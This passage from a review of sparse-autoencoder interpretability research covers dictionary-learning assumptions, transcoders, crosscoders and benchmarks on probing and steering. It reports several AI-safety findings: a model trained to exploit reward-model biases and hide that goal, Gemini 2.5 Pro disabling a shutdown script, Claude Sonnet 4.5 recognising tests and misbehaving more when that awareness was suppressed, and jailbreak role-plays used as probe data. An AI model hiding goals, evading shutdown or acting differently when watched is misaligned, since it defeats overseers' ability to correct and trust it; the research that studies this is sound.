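Bricken and colleagues stated several of these assumptions as hypotheses. They supported the first by citing earlier findings of meaningful directions, and called the sparseness of the world's hidden variables a long-standing hypothesis. They also suggested an exception to the second. Latents for a particular word in a particular context, such as "the" in mathematical prose, might belong to a two-dimensional family indexed by word and context.

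On the fifth, they took an "agnostic position" about whether models are really composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact. But they conjectured that "there is some idealized set of features" that dictionary learning would return if the dictionary's size were unlimited. Later users who treated an SAE's latents as the model's true features were assuming more than the 2023 paper had established, though the paper had encouraged that assumption.

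### Merging, absorption and splitting

The fifth assumption can fail when one property always comes with another. Suppose properties A and B have directions a and b, which are orthogonal and have length 1, and B never occurs without A, as "labrador" never occurs without "dog". An input with both properties has the activation a + b. An SAE with one latent for each property reconstructs this input with two latent activations of 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. A single latent with the unit direction (a + b)/√2 reconstructs it with one activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the merged latent gives the lower loss.

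Since A sometimes occurs alone, it still needs a latent. The table compares the L1 cost of two dictionaries of the same size.

| Input | Latents for a and b | Latents for a and (a + b)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 2 | 1.41 |

In the sparser dictionary, the latent for A does not activate when B is present. David Chanin and colleagues described this effect in 2024 and called it feature absorption. In their example, a latent that seems to detect words starting with S fails to activate on "short", because "short" has its own latent. Someone who used the first latent as a detector would get no warning that it misses such words.

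The example does not depend on the right angle. The sum of two vectors is never longer than their two lengths added together, so the L1 penalty is never larger when one latent points along a combination than when two latents build it. The penalty therefore favors a separate latent for every common combination, as long as the dictionary has room.

This also helps explain feature splitting, in which several narrow latents in a larger dictionary replace a broad latent in a small one. In Bricken and colleagues' dictionary of 512 latents, one latent responded to base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. In a dictionary of 4,096, three latents did. One responded more strongly to letters, another to digits, and the third to strings that encode ordinary text. A dictionary of 16,384 had many more base64 latents.

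Bricken and colleagues treated the splitting as information about the model, and for these latents they had good evidence. The digit latent made the model predict something other than a digit next, which is correct because the tokenizer would have merged two adjacent digits into one token. They inferred that a small dictionary summarises a larger one, but Leask and colleagues later found that larger dictionaries contain entries missing from smaller ones, which counts against that inference.

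### Changing how SAEs enforce sparsity

The L1 penalty also makes latents activate too weakly, an effect called shrinkage. If a property is present with strength 1 and one latent represents it with activation f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the activation is 0.9. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues aimed to remove shrinkage in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They pointed out that the encoder both determines which latents are active and estimates how active they are, and that only the first task needs a penalty. Their gated SAE computes the two separately and applies the L1 penalty only to the first.

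*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* compared gated and ordinary SAEs on three language models, giving the ordinary SAEs dictionaries 50% larger to equalise training compute. Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction, and the shrinkage disappeared. In a blind comparison, people rated randomly chosen latents as uninterpretable (0), perhaps interpretable (1) or interpretable (2). Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, a difference too small to rule out chance.

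A JumpReLU activation function has a similar effect. It sets values below each latent's threshold to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed that their gated encoder is mathematically a JumpReLU encoder when its two parts share their directions. TopK SAEs, which Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI scaled up in 2024, keep the k most active latents for each input and set the rest to zero, so they need no L1 penalty.

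All three designs keep all five assumptions and change only how the SAE enforces the third. Rajamanoharan and colleagues blamed the L1 penalty for the bias and reported a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. They did not report that any assumption about features had failed. In a footnote, they restricted the word "feature" to whatever the SAE learns, interpretable or not, which avoids the question of whether the model has such features. The papers on the other two designs had much the same emphasis. The TopK paper is called *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, and the JumpReLU paper's subtitle begins *Improving Reconstruction Fidelity*.

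None of these designs removes the reason for merging. Under TopK, separate latents for A and B use two of the k places, while a merged latent uses one. When k is too small to represent everything in the input, merging frees a place for another latent and improves the reconstruction.

### Hierarchies and circles

In 2025, Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced Matryoshka SAEs to address absorption. They order the latents and train nested groups of them (the first few, the first few dozen, and so on up to the whole dictionary) to each reconstruct the activations without the remaining latents, adding up the groups' errors. Suppose that the smallest group contains the latent for A but nothing for B. On an input with both properties, the squared error for that group is 1 if the latent is active and 2 if it is silent. In the same way, the loss is now higher if the latent for S-words is silent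 on "short".

Plascencia (2026) reports in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* that Bussmann and colleagues made this case with artificial data whose true features formed a tree. Standard SAEs absorbed the parent features, and the nested dictionaries reduced the problem. The fifth assumption, in its usual form, openly failed here, because sparsity alone did not recover features known to be present. The remedy keeps the idea of a correct dictionary and adds a preference for learning broad features first. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the paper on gated SAEs, was again among the critics.

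The second assumption met its clearest challenge in a paper by Josh Engels and colleagues called *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. Some language models place the seven days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions. If u and v are directions at right angles in the plane of the circle, the day at angle θ is

x = cos θ · u + sin θ · v

An SAE could cover the plane with four latents, for u, −u, v and −v, and the L1 penalty would be between 1 and 1.41 depending on the day. With seven latents, one per day, the penalty is always exactly 1, so a large dictionary will tend to contain the seven. Their labels would be accurate, but only the angles between the directions would show that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday, and someone reading a list of labels would not see those angles. Engels and colleagues reported this failure in their paper's title,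 and researchers have since proposed dictionaries whose entries are small groups of directions.

### Dictionaries for computations

SAEs describe what a layer's activations contain, but not how the model computed them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda gave this as their reason for a new method in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). An SAE latent usually combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. Tracing the latent back through an MLP block therefore produces either an enormous circuit or one that holds only for the text being studied.

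A transcoder has nearly the same equations as an SAE, but it reads the input of an MLP block and tries to predict the block's output. Every latent then has a direction eᵢ that it reads and a direction dᵢ that it writes. The direct contribution of an earlier latent i to a later latent j is

fᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Latent i's contribution is its activation, which depends on the text, multiplied by the dot product of the two directions, which is the same for every text. An activation of 2 and a dot product of 0.3 give a contribution of 0.6. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as good as SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. They reported that SAEs failed at one task, circuit analysis through MLP blocks. Their method still treats features as linear, one-dimensional and sparse.

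In October 2024, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues questioned the fourth assumption, that a feature stays within one layer, in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. They argued that two neighbouring layers of a transformer can work almost in parallel, because both add their outputs to the same running total, so the model could spread one feature over both. A feature may also stay in the running total for many layers, and SAEs trained separately on each layer would then count it once per layer. In their hypothetical example, two features each persist through five layers and combine into a third that persists through three. Separate SAEs would find 13 features, while an ideal method would find 3.

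A crosscoder computes one set of latents from several layers at once and reconstructs all of them:

f = ReLU(Σₗ W_enc,ₗ aₗ + b_enc)
âₗ = W_dec,ₗ f + b_dec,ₗ

Here aₗ is the activation vector at layer l. SAEs and transcoders are special cases in which latents read from one place and write to one place. The change also alters what counts as a feature. A crosscoder latent has a different direction for each layer, rather than the single direction it would have in an SAE, and it counts as one feature because it activates on the same texts at every layer.

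Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder on an 18-layer model with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, which shows that much of the structure is repeated across layers. It needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach a given loss. Most of the crosscoder's latents were strongest in one layer and faded gradually on either side, and their directions drifted from layer to layer more than simple copying would explain. They noted that features might be spread over layers, but that one layer might instead produce a feature and the next only amplify it.

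Lindsey and colleagues stated their reason for loosening the assumption before they presented any results, and they were just as open about what went wrong. A crosscoder can also compare two models by treating them like two layers, but when they tried this, they could not interpret many of the latents. A later update, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reported that latents exclusive to one model, which are the ones someone comparing two models most wants to interpret, tended to be active often and to respond to several unrelated things.

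A cross-layer transcoder combines the two ideas. Each latent reads from one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This makes circuits shorter, but Lindsey and colleagues warned that the causal steps in such shortened circuits probably differ from the model's. If the model computes B from A in one layer and C from B in the next, a latent for A that writes directly to both layers can predict the outputs well without showing that C depends on B.

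### Anthropic after March 2025

In March 2025, *Circuit Tracing* introduced Anthropic's circuit-tracing method, which replaces all the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder. To an outsider, Anthropic may appear to have switched from SAEs to a related family of methods at this point without explaining why. If it had, the switch would be a good candidate for an unstated retreat.

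The dates do not fit well, because Anthropic's researchers had published their reasons for working across layers five months earlier, along with preliminary experiments on cross-layer transcoders. The company's research emphasis did shift. By May 2025 it was releasing software for the new method, as it announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

Anthropic also kept using SAEs. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's capabilities and safety, lists SAE features and circuit-tracing graphs among the "practical tools" that Anthropic tried in the alignment assessment. *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of the methods Anthropic used on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes an SAE trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The SAE's latents had labels such as "avoiding suspicion" and "security bypass".

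Transcoders also assume that features are sparse and linear, and they make circuits easier to trace. Someone who still held that belief would have had good reason to adopt them, so the change of method is not an unstated retreat. But continued use of SAEs doesn't show that researchers still hold all the original assumptions. An auditor can find a latent for "avoiding suspicion" useful without believing that its dictionary is the only correct one. The system card's brief mention of SAEs neither revives nor withdraws the 2023 conjecture about an idealised set of features.

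### What the loss rewards

Absorption and splitting reveal little about how the model represents the world if they come from the loss rather than from the model itself. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) argues that they come from the loss. The paper sets the encoder aside and derives conditions that any dictionary must satisfy to minimise reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty.

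One condition is that no latent may be active only when another is. A "labrador" latent alongside a "dog" latent that is active for every dog violates this condition, unless their directions are identical. Splitting satisfies it by giving each breed its own latent and having none for dogs in general. Absorption satisfies it by turning "dog" into "any dog that is not a labrador". Both replace a hierarchy with mutually exclusive categories, so finding no hierarchy in such a dictionary is not evidence that the model lacks one.

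Dorrell checked the condition on a public SAE trained on the eighth block of GPT-2 small. Its 3,700 active latents form about 14 million ordered pairs, and none violated the condition on web text like that used for training. There were no violations on English Wikipedia either, but there were some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. One latent that responded to French loan words in English text was active throughout French Wikipedia, including every time a certain grammatical latent was active. These results support the theory, and violations also give users an easily computed warning that an SAE no longer suits their text. Dorrell tested only pairs and samples of up to 100 latents, and the conditions are necessary but not sufficient.

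The same reasoning explains why some latents come in pairs with opposite directions and are active on 10% to 50% of inputs, which is not very sparse. Dorrell worked out the best dictionary for a single quantity that varies along one line. If the quantity is away from its minimum less than half the time, one latent is enough. If it is away more often, the best dictionary uses two latents that point in opposite directions, one for high values and one for low. An SAE produces these pairs because it is representing a quantity that is not sparse with activations that cannot be negative.

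Dorrell's result for very large dictionaries conflicts with the 2023 conjecture. If two latents are active on an input, replacing them with one latent that points straight at that input lowers the loss, as in the example of A and B. Repeating the argument for every input leads to an optimum with one latent per data point, or one per group of points on the same ray from the centre. An unlimited dictionary trained to the best possible loss would then return a catalogue of the data, not the idealised model features that Bricken and colleagues had expected. This conclusion assumes perfect minimisation, which a real single-layer encoder may be unable to achieve.

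Plascencia's experiments show that the gap between perfect minimisation and real training can be large. Plascencia built artificial activations to satisfy the first four assumptions. They were sums of 256 known directions in 64 dimensions, with about eight features active at a time, or fewer when some features occurred only together with others. Plascencia trained 200 classical SAEs under ten settings, and none recovered all the directions. None merged two features either, although theory predicts merging at the optimum. Reconstruction was almost perfect, but the best match for a typical true direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.47 to 0.73, below the required 0.95, and the share of active latents was 10 to 28 times too high.

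Training for twice as long made no difference in the one setting where Plascencia tried it. Another 3,300 runs with a more usual training procedure also produced no full recovery and no merges. Doubling the dictionary size helped most, but still only brought the share of features recovered to 3.6%.

The result shows that the fifth assumption can fail when the first four hold, and that good reconstruction does not indicate success. It does not show that recovery is impossible in general, because eight active features in 64 dimensions is a crowded arrangement and the SAEs lacked some of the repairs that practitioners use, such as restarting latents that have stopped activating. Shi and colleagues cite a related warning about evaluation, in which SAEs whose directions had to stay close to their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests.

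### A theory with testable predictions

In most of these changes, researchers revised the penalty, the activation function or the number of layers, but kept the central claim that activations are sparse sums of feature directions. Lakatos would have called this work on the protective belt, and by his standard it is legitimate as long as it leads to successful new predictions.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) derived such predictions in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that an activation vector is f(x) = A z(x), where the columns of A are the directions of "atomic" features and z(x) holds their strengths, at most K of which are above zero. They also assume that no small set of directions nearly cancels out. Their first theorem is that if every combination of K features occurs in enough variety, the atomic features are the only efficient dictionary, and any smaller dictionary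 that is still exact must use at least twice as many entries on some inputs. For example, if each text needs at most 32 atomic features, a smaller dictionary needs at least 64 entries for some text.

Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every morning and might coin one word for the pair. To describe a tree alone, that person would need a second word meaning "without the pavement". Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" would be better, because there would still be only two words and descriptions would be shorter.

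The condition about combinations is demanding, and hierarchies break it, since "labrador" never occurs without "dog". Two further theorems need less. They concern dictionaries that are too small to hold every atom, and they allow a reconstruction that is only approximate. If pᵢ is the share of inputs that contain atom i, a dictionary with m entries recovers the atom whenever

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

Here T(m) is the sum of those shares for all atoms beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. A larger dictionary leaves less in the tail, so it recovers more atoms, starting with the most common. The third theorem extends this to families in which a parent feature is active whenever one of its children is. The guarantees are weak. If prevalence falls with the square of an atom's rank, a dictionary four times as large is guaranteed to recover only about twice as many atoms. Simulations recovered far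 more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

The theory makes three predictions:

- Many features in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one.
- SAEs trained on different data should share the features that are common in both.
- Large enough SAEs should contain both parents and children, so a broad feature that is lost to splitting should come back.

All three contradict the usual view that SAE features are unstable and only become narrower as dictionaries grow. Researchers had found, for example, that SAEs that differ only in their random starting point learn different features. Peng and colleagues tested the predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They used TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on 90 million texts.

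To test the first prediction, they took SAEs with 4,096 latents and looked for matching directions in all five larger sizes. They found matches for 72.6% of the directions in one model and 69.4% in the other. To test the second, they compared pairs of SAEs trained on different collections of text, which shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, a classical method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the shared portion was typically 1% and at most 15%.

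To test the third prediction, the researchers used known hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species. Recovery was best at every level in the two largest sizes. The table shows, for one model, the share of words with each two-letter beginning that activated the latent for words beginning with "a".

| Latents in the SAE | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
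| 2,048 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

In the middle row, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" have absorbed most of the broad latent. In the bottom row, the broad latent reappears alongside its children. The largest SAE also contained more than 100,000 parent-child pairs, including a chain of two that links music to jazz and jazz to John Coltrane.

The apparent conflict between these hierarchies and Dorrell's proof that an optimal dictionary cannot contain a parent and its child arises because the two results concern different kinds of sparsity. An L1 penalty grows with total activation, so merging always reduces it. A TopK SAE can activate up to k latents without penalty, so it gains nothing by merging "dog" and "labrador" while it needs fewer than k. Peng and colleagues' check supports this explanation. They had allowed 32 active latents in the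 smallest SAEs and 128 in the largest, and when they raised the limit for the small ones to match, the dip in the middle disappeared. Splitting may therefore result mainly from too strict a limit on active latents. This supports the theory, but it weakens the table as evidence that size alone brings lost features back.

Peng and colleagues counted two directions as the same if their cosine similarity reached 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees. Directions this similar would almost never occur by chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the matches are real, but they are not close copies. SAEs could also find similar directions because they were trained on similar texts with the same method, whether or not the model is built from atoms. The comparison with principal components makes similar data a less likely explanation, but it cannot rule out the training method, because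 principal component analysis, unlike SAE training, does not favor sparsity.

Peng and colleagues also respond to the work on circles and other curved arrangements. They argue that one-dimensional features can produce such shapes just by being active together, and they show small sets of latents that trace out dates and colours. This preserves the second assumption as a description, since seven latents can describe a week. But matching directions cannot show whether the model computes with seven separate features or with one circle, because that depends on what later layers do.

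The theory has not yet had its hardest test, which is on the intermediate layers of language models. Peng and colleagues tested it on embedding vectors, which are final summaries of a text, but the debate over SAEs has mostly concerned intermediate layers, and they name those as the natural next step. Anthropic's SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet had clusters of similar directions, such as the landmarks of San Francisco grouped around the Golden Gate Bridge. Peng and colleagues attribute such clusters to an L1 penalty that is too high, which leaves each latent a mixture of a shared atom and a specific one. In their own SAEs, the typical cosine similarity between latents for different "a" beginnings fell from 0.144 with about 32,000 latents to 0.008 with 131,072. If they are right, the directions in the San Francisco cluster should also become less similar in a large SAE that allows more latents to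 be active at once.

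## Tests on practical tasks and the retreats that were announced

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so even a good theory of what SAEs should recover is hard to check against the model. In early 2025 several groups instead compared SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks, such as spotting harmful requests or changing what a model writes about.

### Detecting harmful intent

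In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test on recognising chatbot prompts whose user wants something harmful. These included prompts with a jailbreak, wording designed to get a model past its safeguards. A prompt counted as harmful whether or not the model refused it. The team had a stake in the result, since Rajamanoharan had led the work on gated SAEs and the team had released GemmaScope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models.

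Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to do well on prompts unlike the training data. A dense linear probe uses every coordinate of the activations, so it can pick up accidental regularities in its training data. A probe limited to a few SAE latents has fewer ways to do this. If the latents match the concepts the model uses, the sparse probe should work better on unfamiliar prompts.

They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and kept 1,014 similar ones for validation. An unfamiliar set of 3,850 prompts came from other collections and included harmless requests that only look toxic. It also used different jailbreaks, such as an "evil confidant", whereas the training set had a "cocky genius" role-play. Some prompts quoted a harmful request but asked for something innocent, such as counting its words (in training) or repeating it in capitals (in the unfamiliar set).

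The team scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A probe on the best single latent could not fit the training set. Fitting it took several latents; the post gives the number as 5 in one place and about 20 in another. Probes on several latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but did worse than the dense probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

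The gap might have come from the SAEs' training data, which contained no replies from the chat model. Training the SAEs further on real chats closed about half of it. Smith and colleagues also trained dense probes on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered the probes' scores by only about 0.001 on the training prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 when the SAEs had the further training. So the reconstructions had lost information that mattered mostly when the prompts changed.

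The result's implications for the assumptions behind SAEs are less clear. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would lose. The dictionary may lack some of the relevant concepts or have learned them badly. It may also represent misleading regularities as cleanly as real ones. Smith and colleagues suspected a mixture of these. SAEs also could not have won noticeably on this task, since the score to beat was 0.999.

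SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed this and similar clues before comparing the methods. Removing them probably helped the dense probe, which might otherwise have learned them.

### More datasets and stronger baselines

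A single task can give an unrepresentative result. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues, used 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. Some questions were easy, such as whether a text concerns a particular place, and others were hard, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda were co-authors, so this study and DeepMind's are not fully independent.

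Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with five ordinary classifiers under normal conditions and four difficult ones:

- little training data, from 1,024 examples down to 2
- unbalanced classes, with as few as 5% of the examples in one class
- wrong labels, on up to half of the training examples
- changed test data, such as prompts translated into another language

For settings with little data or unbalanced classes, the researchers imitated a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data. They then added SAE probes to the options and checked whether the final test score rose. This avoids the common mistake of training many SAE probes and reporting the one that happens to do best on the test. The simulated practitioner sometimes chose an SAE probe, for up to 40 datasets in some conditions, but the average test score did not improve. Where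 wrong labels or changed data made validation misleading, the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did worse on average.

A latent labeled as detecting mentions of living rooms had an almost perfect score of 0.99 on English sentences containing the phrase "living room". When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The label was accurate for English but suggested a more general concept than the latent had learned.

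Several apparent successes disappeared when Kantamneni and colleagues worked harder on the baselines. Their first SAE probes read only the last token of each text, and beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAEs in 2024, using each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, the SAEs' win rate rose to 19.6%. But the baselines still saw only the last token. The researchers therefore built a baseline that learns where in the text to look:

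score = Σₜ softmax(xₜ · q) × (xₜ · v)

Here xₜ is the activation vector at position t, and q and v are learned directions. The direction q determines how much each position counts, and v determines what the probe detects there. When this baseline was added, the SAEs' win rate fell to 8.7%.

The same happened when they used SAEs to find faults in datasets. A latent that responded to ungrammatical text led them to sentences that CoLA, a well-known grammar dataset, wrongly labels as correct. Logistic regression then found such sentences too, but the single latent was clearly more accurate on the mislabelled examples. SAEs also make it easier to examine several separate clues, which an ordinary classifier blends into one direction.

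Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. Someone who wants to detect a known property and has labelled examples of it has little reason to start with an SAE. This leaves open whether SAEs help someone who does not yet know what to look for.

### Changing what a model writes

Detection shows that information is present, while steering changes the activations and tests whether the model's behaviour follows. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested both on two Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts for each of four layers. They took the concepts from the published labels of GemmaScope latents. To steer, they added a multiple of a direction w to the activation h:

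h ← h + αw

For an SAE, w is the latent's dictionary entry. The simplest alternative, difference in means, takes the average activation on texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average on texts that do not. A language model then rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero, so a response that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question scores zero.

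| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

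SAEs lost at both detection and steering, though not to every method. Linear probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than SAEs. Every steering method that adds a direction scored far below prompting except ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues had invented. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 at detection, partly because a language model had written the examples and left statistical traces in them.

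Wu and colleagues attributed some of the SAEs' poor performance to their labels, which were written by a language model and tended to describe particular words and miss broader concepts. The table supports this for detection, where using labelled examples to choose latents raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, but the same method did not improve steering.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied that better labels do help with steering. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of each post on which it was active and looked for the tag that best matched those shares. They dropped rare tags, filtered out latents that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, these latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as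 the LoRA baseline in *AxBench*, though prompting still worked better overall.

This shows that many latents have the effects their new labels suggest, and that the original comparison underrated SAEs. It is weaker evidence that SAEs perform as well as fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues started with a list of concepts and tested every method on it, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts that SAE latents matched best. The LoRA figure came from the older list, and prompting also scored higher on the new one, probably because tags such as "baseball" are simpler. A fairer test would train LoRA on the new concepts too. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" to the model, more useful for checking a label than for running a product.

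### Finding a planted goal

SAEs look better when researchers don't know in advance what to find. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden goal and asked teams who did not know the goal to discover it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of this test. Researchers gave Claude Haiku 3.5 invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases, such as a liking for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of them and to conceal this.

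Earlier work had found that an AI agent could uncover this goal with the help of an SAE, but only if the SAE's training data included the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the test with SAEs trained on ordinary text, and those did not reliably help either. These SAEs had latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting reward models. The earlier successes may therefore have come partly from using the SAE as an elaborate way to search for suspicious training data. That is useful to a company that has the data, but it is a weaker result than reading a model's goals from its activations.

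### What DeepMind's team announced

When they published the harmful-intent results, Smith and colleagues announced that they were giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They called the results disheartening but said that these alone would not have changed their priorities. Other groups' negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, along with the shortage of clear successes, had also persuaded them. They argued that if SAEs were a large step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat simpler methods.

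They also said which of their beliefs had changed. They had hoped that latents capture a canonical set of true concepts inside the model, but now thought that current SAEs were far from doing so and were unsure whether such concepts exist. They no longer expected a little more work on SAEs to make models easy to understand, and had the same doubt about transcoders and crosscoders. They speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested in SAEs".

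They kept SAEs as a tool for exploring unexplained behaviour and faulty datasets, and said they might resume the research if, for example, there was real progress on problems like absorption. In the same post, they also improved SAEs by changing the penalty to suppress latents active on more than about 10% of tokens.

In December 2025 the team gave up its larger aim, the near-complete reverse-engineering of neural networks. Under its new approach, which it called pragmatic interpretability, researchers start from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, choose a measurable task on today's models that stands in for it (a proxy task), and use the simplest method that works. That method may be prompting, or reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The team argued that work on reverse-engineering networks should continue, but as one effort among many.

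In one of its examples, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down while it was solving maths problems. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they did not need to look at activations.

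In the December post, the researchers also said they thought they had slowed themselves down by spending much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. An SAE with readable latents and no reconstruction error would have been a major success, but nobody expected one. Nobody knew what a smaller but nonzero error meant, or how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. For example, the gated SAE's better trade-off did not show whether it would be better at finding hidden goals.

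Kantamneni and colleagues' results support this regret. They compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024 and found that the latents of newer designs worked only slightly better as probes, a trend that was not statistically significant. Smith and colleagues had found a similar problem with the usual interpretability score, which averages over all latents equally. Suppose 99,000 latents each respond to a rare pair of words and 1,000 unreadable latents represent everything else. The dictionary would score 99%, but a person who looked at the latents active on a typical text would understand few of them. Smith and colleagues recommended also calculating a score that weights each latent by how often it is active.

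By the definitions used here, these are stated retreats, and unusually complete ones. The people who made them had designed and promoted SAEs. They named the belief they were giving up, gave the evidence against it, and separated what they had abandoned from what they still used. The team gave up the idea that SAEs recover a model's true concepts, but it continued to recommend linear probes and steering, which both rely on the surviving belief that properties correspond to directions.

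Both announcements were online posts, and the first was described by its authors as a collection of results they did not think suited to a paper. Someone who read only the team's papers on SAE designs would not learn that the team had changed its mind.

### Objections to the pragmatic turn

One reader thanked Nanda for the December post and added, "Most people pivot quietly." The commenter, a long-standing sceptic of interpretability, had left it out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 research agenda, and thought the outcome had been foreseeable. The remark is one person's impression of how researchers behave, and the commenter gave no count of quiet changes.

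Another reader objected to the reasoning behind the new approach because important discoveries often come from curiosity, and their uses are nearly impossible to predict. The reader argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. The team's deadlines are much shorter, since it aims to learn within about two weeks whether a direction is promising. The team conceded that the objection might be right and that its members disagreed about how much undirected research to do. It replied that too many researchers already follow their curiosity, given the results, and that team members may continue past two weeks if they make a deliberate decision to do so. That is a reasonable answer for one team, but it depends on a guess about how the rest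 of the field spends its time.

Proxy tasks can also mislead. The team gave the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which could do very well on a test and still miss every planned deception. The team's main example of success has a similar weakness. Anthropic's safety tests had found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction that represented this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The DeepMind researchers acknowledged that the direction might also contain something related to misalignment, so subtracting it could have caused the behaviour it seemed to reveal. They thought this unlikely in the Sonnet case, but a proxy task that counts only misaligned responses cannot rule it out.

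The tests that prompted the retreat are open to the same objection as reconstruction error, which was a poor guide to usefulness. How well a method classifies prompts may be a poor guide to whether it will help someone understand a model. The team replied that a proxy task can test understanding, as the search for a planted goal does, and that researchers should replace a task when it stops measuring progress toward the real aim.

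### Probes, steering and descriptions in words

Barez and colleagues list pragmatic interpretability as one of six orientations in the field in 2026. The others include the ambitious search for complete mechanisms and an "introspective" approach in which models help interpret themselves. The tools that now compete with SAEs rest on their own assumptions.

Linear probes need little compute, and Smith and colleagues expected them to be useful for monitoring deployed models. Researchers who use a probe have to think of the property first, and they assume that it corresponds to one direction and that the labelled examples represent it well. A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the property. The *AxBench* table is a reason for caution, because the directions that detected concepts well were bad at steering the model.

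Steering directly tests how adding a direction affects a model's behaviour. It assumes that the direction changes the intended property and little else. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers computed directions from the difference between a prompt that told the model it was being tested and a matched prompt that did not. Any other difference between the two prompts would also become part of the direction. For every steering method they tested, Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions.

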